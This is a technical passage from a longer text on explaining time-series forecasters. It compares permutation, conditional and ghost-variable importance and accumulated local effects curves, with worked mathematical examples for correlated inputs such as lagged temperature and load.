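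The marginal approach suits questions about the trained network itself, such as whether it will misbehave if a sensor fails, whether it uses an input that it shouldn't, or why it produced a strange forecast from a corrupted record. For these questions, testing the specific failure is better than randomly shuffling the input, which mixes likely faults with impossible ones. The conditional approach suits questions about the system that generated the data. It also suits operators who will retrain the network and want conclusions that will still hold afterward. An analyst without access to the model can use only the conditional approach. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), for example, estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, so it can only be true to the data.

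Sometimes the analyst can avoid the dispute by shuffling correlated inputs as a block. Moving $x_1$ and $x_2$ together from the same donor keeps $x_2=d\,x_1$, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ get the same importance, $2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_2)$. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the inputs fall into mutually independent groups, and each group counts as a single player in the Shapley calculation, the marginal and conditional versions are equal and the explanations are stable. Forecasting inputs rarely form independent groups. Grouping all the lags of temperature with its smoothed versions and dew point removes the worst mismatches, but temperature still follows the season and the time of day, as do load and the calendar terms. Shuffling the weather channels as a group can therefore still put a January donor window into a July sample, which is an impossible combination.

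## The mathematics of conditional importance

A January donor window in a July sample gives a misleading reading because the donor's values do not fit the rest of the input. Conditional importance limits the replacement to values that are plausible alongside the other inputs. For each sample, the analyst draws a new value $\tilde x_j$ from $p(x_j\mid x_{-j})$, the distribution of input $j$ given all the others, without using the outcome. The score is the rise in error:

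$$\mathrm{CI}_j=\mathbb E\,\ell\big(Y,f(\tilde x_j,X_{-j})\big)-\mathbb E\,\ell\big(Y,f(X)\big).$$

If input $j$ is independent of the others, conditional importance is the same as ordinary permutation importance. If the others determine it exactly, every draw from $p(x_j\mid x_{-j})$ equals the original value and the score is zero. Analysts rarely know this distribution, so practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate the draw.

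Conditional importance comes from Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. An ordinary shuffle tests the null hypothesis that an input is independent of both the outcome and the other inputs, because only then does shuffling leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A positive score can therefore come from either kind of dependence. Strobl and colleagues wanted to test only whether the input and the outcome are independent once the other inputs are known. In their example, hospitals with more surgical complications also have higher mortality, but both follow from how ill the patients are. Once severity of illness is known, the complication rate adds little or nothing to a prediction of mortality.

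### Shuffling within bins

The 2008 method is for random forests and uses the trees themselves to decide which examples are similar.

1. For each tree, record the accuracy on the examples left out of its training.
2. Collect every cutpoint at which the tree splits one of the conditioning inputs, and cut the whole input space at all of them, which produces a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle input $j$ among the left-out examples in the same cell, and record the accuracy again.
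4. Average the loss of accuracy over the trees.

A neural forecaster has no cutpoints, so the analyst has to choose the bins. Suppose two normally distributed inputs correlate at 0.9 and the forecaster is linear. Shuffling one input within bins of the other gives 30% of the ordinary permutation importance with four equally filled bins and 22% with ten. This share approaches 19% as the bins narrow, so ten bins are nearly enough for one conditioning input.

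Conditional permutation is much harder with a week of hourly values. Splitting only 20 of the 168 lags in half creates over a million possible cells, and a sample alone in its cell has nothing to swap with, which pulls the score towards zero. Widening the cells until each holds enough samples may force the model to extrapolate again, as Zhu and Apley point out.

Strobl and colleagues reduce the problem by conditioning only on inputs whose correlation with input $j$ reaches some threshold, 0.2 in their simulations. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) treats a threshold in the algorithm as a setting that moves the score towards the conditional or the ordinary version. Restricting donors to the same month is a crude form of the same method. It prevents January values from replacing July values but still breaks the link between this morning's temperature and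 last night's.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, replace the bins with a second model. This auxiliary model predicts input $j$ from the other inputs. The analyst keeps the predicted part and shuffles only the residuals:

$$\tilde x_{i,j}=\hat\nu_j(x_{i,-j})+\big[x_{\pi(i),j}-\hat\nu_j(x_{\pi(i),-j})\big],$$

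where $\hat\nu_j$ is the auxiliary model and $\pi$ is a random reordering of the samples. Suppose the temperature in the last hour was 15.5 °C and the auxiliary model predicts 14 °C from the rest of the window. If the donor day was 0.8 °C colder than its own prediction, the forecaster receives 13.2 °C. Chamma and colleagues use a deep neural network as the main model and a random forest as the auxiliary one. They repeat the shuffle many times, average the rise in error, and divide it by its standard deviation to test whether it differs from zero. They also describe a variant that draws the replacement from values in the same leaf of the auxiliary forest, which amounts to binning with learned bins.

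An ordinary shuffle can assign importance to a useless input. In a linear model trained on a finite sample, an input with no effect usually gets a small non-zero coefficient, and the errors in the other coefficients correlate with it because the inputs are correlated. Even a very large test set does not bring the resulting score to zero. Shuffling only the input's residuals removes the problem, because they are uncorrelated with the other inputs.

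### Ghost variables and learned generators

In *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, Delicado and Peña (2019) leave out the residual. They replace input $j$ with a ghost variable, which is its prediction from the other inputs, and measure the input's relevance as the mean squared change in the forecast.

Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, apply this to lags. Their forecaster predicts the next value of a series from its last $p$ values, $\hat y_t=f(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p})$. To score lag $h$, they fit a linear regression of that lag on the other $p-1$ lags and put its prediction in the lag's place:

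$$\hat y^{*}_{t-h}=\hat\beta_0+\sum_{i\neq h}\hat\beta_i\,y_{t-i},\qquad \hat y^{(g)}_{t,h}=f(y_{t-1},\dots,\hat y^{*}_{t-h},\dots,y_{t-p}).$$

They then average over $N$ test times to get the autorelevance function, named by analogy with the autocorrelation function, in two versions:

$$\mathrm{ARF}^{\mathrm{MSPD}}_h=\frac1N\sum_t\big(\hat y_t-\hat y^{(g)}_{t,h}\big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{ARF}^{\mathrm{MSE}}_h=\frac1N\sum_t\Big[\big(y_t-\hat y^{(g)}_{t,h}\big)^2-\big(y_t-\hat y_t\big)^2\Big].$$

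The MSPD version measures how much the forecast changes, and the MSE version measures how much its error increases. The first can be positive while the second is negative. If the network has fitted noise in some lag, replacing that lag with its ghost removes the noise, so the forecast changes but its error falls.

Cardenas and colleagues also try replacing the missing lag with the forecaster's own one-step-ahead prediction. This needs no auxiliary model, but the prediction uses only values before the lag. The values after it stay in the window, so the replacement can fit badly with the hour that follows.

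Ghosts also have a weakness with non-linear forecasters. If a heating system is either on (1) or off (0) and the other inputs don't determine which, its ghost may be 0.5, a value absent from the network's training data. Shuffling residuals can also produce impossible values, whereas sampling from a leaf always returns 0 or 1.

A learned generator can handle more complicated series. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2023) introduces WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), which trains a small recurrent network to generate a channel's values over several steps from all earlier observations. To score the value at step $a$ for the prediction at step $b$, WinIT replaces the channel's values from $a$ to $b$ with generated ones and measures the change in the predicted probabilities. It then does the same from $a+1$ to $b$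 and subtracts the second change from the first to isolate the contribution of step $a$. An earlier method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), also uses a generator but scores an observation only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step.

The WinIT generator conditions only on the past, so the temperature it generates for a replaced step can contradict the dew point recorded at that step. The score measures the change in the prediction rather than in its error, so it can be positive for an input that adds no accuracy.

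### Theorem 2

In a linear model, let $\delta_j$ be the residual from regressing input $j$ on the other inputs, and let $\omega_j$ be its variance, the part of the input's variance that the others cannot explain. Conditional importance, dropping the input and refitting, and shuffling the input and refitting all measure $\hat\beta_j^2\omega_j$, up to a constant factor (Theorem 2 of Hooker and Mentch, which also appears in the later paper by Hooker and colleagues).

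The input is the sum of a part that the other inputs predict and a remainder $\delta_j$. If the analyst drops the input and refits, the other coefficients adjust to take over the predictable part, so the new model loses only $\hat\beta_j\delta_j$ and the squared error rises by $\hat\beta_j^2\omega_j$. Refitting on a shuffled copy gives the same result, because least squares assigns a column of noise a coefficient near zero. A conditional draw with the model held fixed replaces $\delta_j$ with an independent copy $\delta_j'$. This changes the forecast by $\hat\beta_j(\delta_j'-\delta_j)$, which has variance $2\hat\beta_j^2\omega_j$. A ghost variable sets $\delta_j$ to zero, so its relevance is again $\hat\beta_j^2\omega_j$, as Delicado and Peña prove.

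The literature is inconsistent about the factor of two. The 2019 statement of the theorem also applies it to shuffling and refitting, which the argument above contradicts. The published version omits it and equates conditional importance with the loss from dropping the input. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) corrects this mistake and proposes averaging the forecasts over several conditional draws before computing the error. With $K$ draws the factor becomes $1+1/K$, which is 2 for one draw and 1.02 for fifty, and the analyst can divide by it. The factor does not affect the ranking of inputs, but it matters when an analyst compares a conditional score with a retraining result.

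The relation also holds for a non-linear forecaster $f$ if it is the best possible forecast under squared error. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that refitting such a forecaster without input $j$ increases the loss by the average variance of $f(X)$ given the other inputs. Conditional importance is twice this increase, again because it compares two independent draws, so $\mathrm{CI}_j=2U_j$, where $U_j$ is the unique predictive information defined earlier. The relation does not hold for other error measures. For example, the ratio is $\sqrt2$ with absolute error, normally distributed inputs and a linear forecaster that makes no errors.

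If two inputs have unit variance and correlation $r$, each leaves $1-r^2$ of the other's variance unexplained, so an input with coefficient $b$ has a conditional importance of $b^2(1-r^2)$. This is 19% of $b^2$ at $r=0.9$ and about 8% at $r=0.96$, the correlation between two sunlight inputs at the Porto solar plant.

Neighbouring lags also shrink each other's scores, by an amount that depends on their position. Suppose each value in a series depends on the past only through the previous value, and consecutive values have a correlation of $r = 0.9$. The two neighbours of a lag inside the window leave $(1-r^2)/(1+r^2)$, or 10.5%, of its variance unexplained. The newest lag has only one neighbour, which leaves 19% unexplained. If the forecaster gives both lags the same weight, the newest scores 1.8 times as high.

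### The seven-day means again

The two seven-day means $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ correlate at $6/7$, and the forecaster computes $7(a_t-a_{t-1})$. Given $a_{t-1}$, the variance left in $a_t$ is

$$\frac{s^2}{7}\Big(1-\frac{36}{49}\Big)=\frac{13s^2}{343}.$$

Multiplying by the squared coefficient, 49, gives $13s^2/7$, the loss from refitting without $a_t$. If the daily values average zero, the ghost of $a_t$ is $\tfrac67a_{t-1}$. Replacing $a_t$ with its ghost makes the forecast $-a_{t-1}$, which is also the best forecast from $a_{t-1}$ alone.

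| Measure for $a_t$ | Value |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | $14s^2$ |
| Conditional importance | $26s^2/7\approx3.7s^2$ |
| Ghost relevance | $13s^2/7\approx1.9s^2$ |
| Refitting without $a_t$ | $13s^2/7\approx1.9s^2$ |

Conditional importance also depends much less on window length than permutation importance does. For means over $m$ days, it equals $(4-2/m)s^2$, so going from seven days to thirty raises it only from $3.7s^2$ to $3.9s^2$, while permutation importance more than quadruples.

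The score is not small despite the strong correlation, because the forecast depends on the difference between the two means and neither can replace the other. On its own, $a_{t-1}$ explains only a fourteenth of the target's variance. If the forecaster also receives the daily values $y_t$ and $y_{t-7}$, any three of the four inputs determine the fourth, because $y_t-y_{t-7}=7(a_t-a_{t-1})$. Each input then has a conditional importance of exactly zero, even though the four together determine the target.

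### Unique information, and the dispute over it

Conditional importance best answers one of the three questions people ask about an input, namely what the input adds once all the others are known. But it measures how well this particular forecaster uses the added information, and it equals $2U_j$ only when the forecaster is close to the best possible.

Conditional importance is a poor measure of model reliance. If an input adds no information about the outcome beyond the other inputs, replacing it with a conditional draw leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged. The expected error therefore stays the same for any network, however heavily it uses the input. In the earlier example of two forecasters that never disagree, each input determines the other, so both inputs score zero under both forecasters, even though $f_1$ computes its forecast from $x_2$ alone. The score also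 doesn't answer the causal question, since last night's temperature can score low even if a cold night raises demand.

Hooker and Mentch prefer conditional measures and refitting to ordinary shuffling because they keep the model near its training data. They recognise that correlated inputs then score low relative to their coefficients, which they call the "compensation effect". In a linear model, this can be corrected by dividing each input's score by the part of its variance that the other inputs don't explain. For other models, they trust only removing or shuffling pairs of inputs together and refitting. More recently, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also supported conditional measures. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, they propose a conditional version of model reliance that first transforms the inputs towards a normal distribution. Rudin,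 one of the co-authors, had helped define the original, unrestricted version.

Zhu and Apley object that "underestimation of importance is just as concerning" as extrapolation. Their example is a linear model with two correlated inputs and a third independent of both. For instance, let the forecaster be $b(x_1+x_2)+0.5b\,x_3$, where each input has unit variance and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.9.

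| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | $2b^2$ | $2b^2$ | $0.5b^2$ |
| Conditional importance | $0.38b^2$ | $0.38b^2$ | $0.5b^2$ |
| Refitting without the input | $0.19b^2$ | $0.19b^2$ | $0.25b^2$ |
| Share of forecast variance (Du and colleagues) | $1.9b^2$ | $1.9b^2$ | $0.25b^2$ |

Conditional importance ranks $x_3$ first, but refitting without both $x_1$ and $x_2$ increases the loss by $3.8b^2$, fifteen times the increase from refitting without $x_3$. If an operator cancelled the data feeds for $x_1$ and $x_2$ because both had low scores, the loss would increase by ten times the sum of the increases from refitting without each one separately.

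Du and colleagues propose the alternative in the last row of the table. They map the inputs to independent hidden variables, score those variables, and divide each score among the original inputs according to how strongly each input varies with that variable. With normally distributed inputs and a linear model, the shares add up to the variance of the forecast. Correlated inputs still receive credit, but the result depends on the mapping the analyst chooses, and a large share does not mean that the input is needed.

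Du and colleagues see the dispute as one about purpose, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. They consider conditional importance suitable for deciding whether to acquire one more measurement, and an input's predictive value on its own suitable for screening and finding substitutes. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter to the editor about random forests, concedes that the name "conditional variable importance" may mislead. It also calls the ordinary score for an input that merely correlates with an influential one "not outright wrong".

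Zhu and Apley are right that a list of separate conditional scores is a bad summary of what drives a forecast. Their objection is weaker when an operator is deciding whether to keep paying for one weather feed, because a near-zero score is then correct. Scoring the temperature-related inputs as one block addresses much of the objection, if the analyst replaces the block with a draw conditioned on the calendar and past load. The inputs in the block then no longer mask each other's contributions.

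### When the conditional model is poor

With residual shuffling and a linear forecaster, the replacement differs from the original by the difference of two residuals, so the score is $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the auxiliary model's mean squared error. A poor auxiliary model therefore raises the score. In the seven-day example, a good auxiliary model explains 73% of the variance of $a_t$ and gives a score of $3.7s^2$. One that explains only half gives $7s^2$, and one that always predicts the mean gives $14s^2$, which is the ordinary permutation importance. Overfitting lowers the score. Chamma and colleagues train the auxiliary forest on the test set, and if the residuals come from samples that the forest has already fitted, both the residuals and the score are too small.

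Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a "double robustness" property for inputs that add nothing. The score of such an input tends to zero if either the conditional draws are accurate or the forecaster has learned to ignore the input. In a linear setting with normal inputs, the bias for these inputs shrinks as $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the training sample size, compared with $1/n$ for refitting. But a network trained on near-duplicate inputs may not ignore the redundant one. The forecaster $f_3=b\,x_2+c\,(x_2-d\,x_1)$ uses $x_1$ although it adds nothing, and an auxiliary model with mean squared error $v$ then gives $x_1$ a score of $2c^2d^2v$, which can be high even for small $v$ if $c$ is large.

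Residual shuffling also assumes that the size of the residuals does not depend on the other inputs. *LUCID* (2026) gives a counterexample in which $x_2$ has a standard normal distribution, $x_1$ has mean zero and standard deviation $|x_2|$, and the model outputs $x_1$. Shuffled residuals have variance 1 everywhere, but the correct variance is $x_2^2$. The average importance is still correct, at 2, but the importance at individual points is wrong. If the model output $x_1x_2$ instead, the average would also be wrong, at 4 instead of 6.

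Solar forecasting has a similar problem. Sunlight is exactly zero at night and uncertain at noon, so moving a noon residual to midnight produces positive or negative sunlight at night. Shuffling residuals only among samples from the same hour and season avoids most of these impossible values.

Other ways of drawing values have their own drawbacks. The package *xplainfi* (2026) offers a sampler that assumes normally distributed inputs, which is fast but handles only numbers, and one based on random forests, which also handles categories but takes more computation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that samplers based on the normal distribution perform poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate. A forecaster that uses a week of hourly load and temperature has 336 inputs with 56,616 variances and covariances, too many to estimate reliably from a year of daily samples without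 further assumptions. Cardenas and colleagues warn that their one-step-ahead replacement depends on the forecaster, so a poor forecaster produces noisy replacements and misleading scores for its own lags.

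## The mathematics of accumulated local effects

Conditional importance needs a model of how one input depends on the rest, which is hard to fit for a window of 336 numbers. Accumulated local effects (ALE) can be computed without one. ALE moves an input slightly in each sample, so the other inputs remain reasonably consistent with it, then adds up the small changes in the forecast to draw a curve. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed ALE as a replacement for the PDP.

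### Three curves for one input

The PDP at a value $v$ averages the forecast over all samples, including those in which input $j$ was nowhere near $v$. One obvious repair is to average only over samples in which the input really was close to $v$. This gives the conditional-mean plot, which Apley calls an M plot:

$$M_j(v)=\mathbb E\,[f(v,X_{-j})\mid X_j=v].$$

The conditional-mean plot uses only realistic input combinations, but it includes the effects of correlated inputs. If $f=x_1+x_2^2$, the curve for $x_1$ is $v+\mathbb E[X_2^2\mid X_1=v]$, where the second term is the average contribution of $x_2$ when $x_1=v$. A regression that omits a relevant correlated variable has the same problem.

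ALE also averages over samples near $v$, but it averages the slope of the forecast and then integrates:

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v)=\int_{z_0}^{v}\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(z,X_{-j})\,\Big|\,X_j=z\right]dz-C_j.$$

Here $z_0$ lies just below the smallest observed value, and the constant $C_j$ makes the curve average zero over the data.

*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) works out all three curves for a small example. The input $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The forecast is $1-x_1-x_2$ when $x_1+x_2 \le 1$, and zero otherwise.

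| Curve for $x_1$ | $v$ from 0 to 0.5 | $v$ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | $(1-v)^2/2$ | $(1-v)^2/2$ |
| Conditional mean | $1-2v$ | $0$ |
| ALE, up to a constant | $-v$ | $-0.5$ |

The ALE curve shows that, on the data, the forecast falls with $x_1$ at slope −1 up to 0.5 and is flat after that. The conditional mean falls twice as fast because $x_2$ rises along with $x_1$. The PDP keeps falling beyond 0.5 because it pairs values that never occur together, such as $x_1=0.7$ and $x_2=0.1$.

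### Computing the curve from data

Apley's estimator replaces the slope with a difference and the integral with a sum.

1. Cut the observed range of input $j$ into $K$ bins with about the same number of samples in each, so that the bin edges $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_K$ are quantiles.
2. For each sample, run the forecaster with input $j$ at the lower edge of the sample's own bin and again at the upper edge. Leave the other inputs as observed, and subtract.
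3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the bin that contains $v$.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the samples.

Before the last step, the estimate is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{i,j}\in N_k}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\big],$$

where $N_k$ is the $k$-th bin, $n_k$ is the number of samples in it, and $k(v)$ is the bin that contains $v$. Each sample takes two runs of the forecaster however many bins there are. A year of daily forecasts therefore takes 730 runs, against 7,300 for a PDP with twenty grid values.

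Consider six samples of two inputs: (0, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 6) and (6, 5). The inputs correlate at 0.89. Suppose the forecaster has learned

$$f=x_1+2x_2+6\max(0,\,|x_1-x_2|-2).$$

The last term is zero unless the inputs differ by more than 2, which never happens in the data, so training would not remove it. The calculation below uses three bins for $x_1$, with edges at 0, 2, 4 and 6.

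| Sample | Bin | Forecast at lower edge | Forecast at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 to 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 to 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 2 to 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 2 to 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| (5, 6) | 4 to 6 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| (6, 5) | 4 to 6 | 14 | 16 | 2 |

The accumulated curve is 0, 2, 4 and 6 at the four edges, or −4, −2, 0 and 2 after centring. Its slope of 1 is the coefficient of $x_1$. The PDP at the same four points is 17, 12, 12 and 19, a U shape that comes entirely from the last term. At $x_1=0$, for example, the PDP includes the pair (0, 6), where that term alone adds 24. The conditional mean, estimated by averaging the actual forecasts in each bin, rises from 4 to 16.5 as the bin's average $x_1$ goes from 1 to 5.5, a slope of about 2.8, which is nearly three times the coefficient.

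### What the differences cancel

In every row of the table, the term $2x_2$ appears in both forecasts and cancels in the difference. Apley compares this to paired differences in an experiment, which block out a nuisance factor. More generally, if $f=f_j(x_j)+g(x_{-j})$, the difference for every sample in bin $k$ is $f_j(z_k)-f_j(z_{k-1})$, so ALE recovers $f_j$ up to a constant, however the inputs are correlated. The PDP also has this property, called additive recovery, but the conditional-mean plot does not.

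The PDP also recovers the shape of $f_j$ when the contributions multiply, even if the inputs are correlated. ALE does so only when input $j$ is independent of the inputs it multiplies. Apley doubts that this is a real disadvantage. In his example, $f=x_1x_2$ and the inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The PDP for $x_1$ is flat at zero. The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho z$ when $x_1=z$, so the ALE curve at $x_1=v$ is $\rho(v^2-1)/2$. (The 2016 manuscript omits the factor of one half.) If $\rho>0$, $x_2$ tends to be positive when $x_1$ is high, so raising $x_1$ tends to raise the forecast. When $x_1$ is low, raising it tends to lower the forecast. Apley advises against reading either curve without the plot for the pair when the interaction is this strong.

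The curved answer also depends less on which of two similar functions the forecaster learns. When two inputs are strongly correlated, $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ are hard to tell apart in training, because they differ by $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$, which averages only 0.04 at $\rho=0.96$. *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (2015) describes this problem in regression, where curved effects of single inputs can stand in for an interaction. The ALE curves for the two functions are almost the same, $0.48(v^2-1)$ and $0.50(v^2-1)$. The PDP is flat for $x_1x_2$ and a parabola for the other function, so it could change completely from one training run to the next.

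### Slopes for the seven-day means

In the seven-day-mean example, the forecast is $f=7(a_t-a_{t-1})$, where $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ are the seven-day means as of today and yesterday. The slope in $a_t$ is 7 everywhere, so the ALE curve is a straight line with slope 7, the same as the PDP. The conditional-mean plot has slope 1, because $a_{t-1}$ tends to rise by $6/7$ of a unit with each unit of $a_t$.

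Each ALE step here is realistic. Given $a_{t-1}$, the other mean still varies with a standard deviation of $0.19s$, so a bin of width $0.1s$ stays among values that occur. Such a step corresponds to a change of $0.7s$ in today's value alone. But the curve adds up steps from different days. Days in the lowest bins have a low $a_{t-1}$ and days in the highest bins have a high one, and no day goes from one end to the other with $a_{t-1}$ fixed. Between two standard deviations below the mean and two above, the ALE curve rises by $10.6s$, while the average forecast on the corresponding days differs by only $1.5s$.

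ALE therefore avoids distant extrapolation, but it still describes a change in one smoothed value alone, which never happens in the data over that range. Apley considers conditional-mean plots of little use for finding the effect of a single input, and he is right about the slope of $f$. But an operator who wants to know how forecasts differ between warm and cool weeks needs the slope of 1, and only the conditional-mean plot, of the three, gives it.

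### From a curve to an importance score

The variance of an ALE curve over the data is a simple importance score, which Zhu and Apley call the main-effect score. Because the curve averages over the other inputs, the score can miss an input that affects the forecast mainly through interactions. Zhu and Apley therefore developed path ALE, which uses the same two model runs per sample but does not average the differences within each bin.

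1. Link one difference from each bin to form a path across the range of input $j$. With $n/K$ samples in each bin, there are $n/K$ paths.
2. Add up the differences along each path to get one curve per path.
3. Shift the curves so that they are all zero at a common point near the middle of the range.
4. Take the variance over all the curves and all the observed values of the input.

Zhu and Apley give the example $f=x_1+x_2+2(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$, where the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The slope in $x_1$ is $2x_2$, which averages 1, so the main-effect score is the variance of $x_1$, or $1/12$. The paths are lines with slopes between 0 and 2, and their variance, the path score, is $1/9$. The extra $1/36$ is the variance of the interaction term. They prove that the path score is never below the main-effect score and that the two are equal only if input $j$ does not interact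 with any other input.

The result depends on how the analyst links the differences. The simplest rule joins the smallest difference in each bin, then the second smallest, and so on. If the model is jagged, as a random forest is, the lowest path accumulates negative noise from every bin and the highest path positive noise, which inflates the score. Zhu and Apley's alternative, connected paths, joins samples whose other inputs are similar. It chooses the other input that best separates large differences from small ones, then splits the samples in every bin at that bin's median for the input. It repeats this until each group has one sample per bin. Zhu and Apley saw no substantial inflation in neural networks under either rule.

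They also fitted a neural network to hourly bike rentals. A flag for working days ranked fifth of ten inputs by main effect but second by path ALE, because it mainly changes the daily cycle, which loses its rush-hour peaks on days off.

For a linear forecaster, path ALE equals $\hat\beta_j^2\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ regardless of how the inputs are correlated. In the earlier example with $f=b(x_1+x_2)+0.5b\,x_3$, the two correlated inputs score $b^2$ each and the independent one scores $0.25b^2$, whereas conditional importance ranks the independent input first. The path ALE scores are half the ordinary permutation importances, and they avoid the distant extrapolation that makes permutation unreliable for flexible models.

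Path ALE shares some weaknesses with permutation importance. The score for $a_t$ in the seven-day example is $7s^2$, which is 3.5 times the variance of the target, and with thirty-day means it is $30s^2$. Spreading one coefficient over $m$ near-identical inputs cuts each score to $1/m^2$ of its value. Correlation doesn't shrink path ALE scores for a given set of coefficients, but it can change which coefficients the network learns. The score is also computed without the outcomes, so an input can appear important even if the network has only fitted noise in it. Zhu and Apley accept this because they want to describe the fitted function, whether or not it is a good one.

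### Bin width and thin data

ALE avoids extrapolation only if the bins are narrow. In the six-sample example, a single bin from 0 to 6 gives an average difference of 2 instead of 6. The PDP also rises by 2, from 17 to 19. In general, a one-bin ALE curve rises by the same amount as the PDP over the full range.

The required bin width depends on how much the input varies once the others are known. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.96, the standard deviation of one given the other is 0.28 times its overall standard deviation. Quantile bins are narrow in the middle of the distribution and wide at the ends. With ten bins and a year of daily samples of a normally distributed input, the middle bins are 0.25 standard deviations wide and the outermost about 1.6. The curve is therefore least reliable in extreme cold and heat, where a grid operator may most want to use it.

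Adding bins leaves fewer samples in each. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sampling variance of an ALE curve with $K$ bins and $n$ samples grows roughly as $K/n$, while that of a PDP depends only on $1/n$. Once either curve is centred, this variance comes only from interactions. An empty bin also biases the ALE estimate.

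In one simulation, Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted a boosted-tree model to data in which two inputs correlate at 0.9. They computed ALE and PDP curves at 100 grid points, using either all 1,250 training samples or 250 held-out samples. For one of the correlated inputs, the variance of the ALE curve over repeated runs was 0.10 with the training samples and 0.60 with the held-out ones, while the variance of the PDP barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.24. They found no systematic harm from using training data and recommend it for its larger sample, or else averaging the curves from several cross-validation folds. Their samples are independent, whereas two 168-hour windows that start a day apart share 144 hours, so a year of daily forecasts contains less information than 365 independent samples.

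*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) chooses the bins automatically. Its algorithm looks for bins within which the slope is nearly constant, with a minimum number of samples in each. In an example with 60 samples, five equal bins smoothed away part of the curve, and fifty produced a very noisy curve. The algorithm used six bins where the curve bends and one wide bin where it is flat.

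DALE, the 2022 method, computes the slope at each observed sample from the network's gradient, so the bins affect only the resolution of the plot. For 336 inputs and a year of daily samples, Apley's estimator needs 245,280 runs of the forecaster. DALE needs 8,760 backward passes for a 24-hour horizon, one for each sample and forecast hour, because each pass gives the slopes for all the inputs.

### Very strong correlation

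Gradients remove the need to evaluate the forecaster at artificial points, but if $x_1$ never changes alone, its slope still describes a change that never occurs in the data. The forecasters $f_1=b\,x_2$ and $f_3=b\,x_2+c(x_2-d\,x_1)$ agree on every possible input because $x_2$ always equals $d\,x_1$, yet the ALE slope for $x_1$ is 0 under $f_1$ and $-cd$ under $f_3$ for any choice of bins. ALE handled the product example better because the two functions there differ by a squared gap, whose slope is close to zero near the data. Here the difference is linear in the gap $x_2-d\,x_1$, so its slope is constant and does not shrink near the data.

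*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, warns that ALE curves for strongly correlated inputs are hard to interpret separately and recommends plotting the inputs together. Apley defines such a plot for pairs, which takes four model runs per sample. But a 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, more than the number of daily samples in a year, and strong correlation leaves most of them empty. Moving both inputs at once is simpler for near-duplicates. Raising $x_1$ by one unit and $x_2$ by $d$ raises the forecast by $bd$ under both $f_1$ and $f_3$.

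### Interactions and drifting series

In the example by Goldstein and colleagues, the outcome falls with $X_2$ at slope −5 for half the samples and rises at slope 5 for the rest, so the ALE curve is as flat as the PDP. The 2023 method by Gkolemis and colleagues adds the standard deviation of the local slopes, which is 5 here, and plots the distribution of slopes in each bin, which reveals the two groups. Wide bins can exaggerate the spread, because a curve that bends within a bin also produces varying slopes.

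Interactions also make the curve depend on the period from which the samples come. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, take $f=x_1x_2$ with independent inputs. The ALE curve and the PDP for $x_1$ are then both straight lines whose slope is the mean of $x_2$, so they are flat when that mean is zero and tilt when it shifts, even though $f$ stays the same. An analyst who draws curves for two different years may therefore think the forecaster's response to temperature has changed when only the weather has. To compare two versions of a forecaster, the analyst should compute both curves on the same samples.

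A trend creates a related problem within a single curve. If load grows steadily for five years, the lowest bins for past load contain mostly the earliest samples and the highest bins mostly the latest. The local slopes at the two ends of the curve then come from periods that may also differ in prices, solar capacity and weather, but they are added together as if they came from one period.

### One lag among hundreds

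García-García and colleagues recommend ALE for economic series because it handles correlated and autocorrelated inputs better than the PDP. That holds for each individual curve, but a window of 168 hourly temperatures has 168 curves. Suppose a forecaster returns the average of the window. The ALE slope for each hour is $1/168$, or 0.006, so every curve looks flat, even though raising the whole week by one degree raises the forecast by one degree. If consecutive hours correlate at 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the conditional-mean slope for an hour in the middle of the window is about 0.11.

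Arbitrary details of training may also affect which lags have steep curves. In *ATEMPO* (2026), two transformer forecasters did slightly better with 48 selected hours than with the full 336-hour window, so different sets of lags can support similar accuracy. But the error of Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster built for long contexts, fell by 18.0% when it received the full window.

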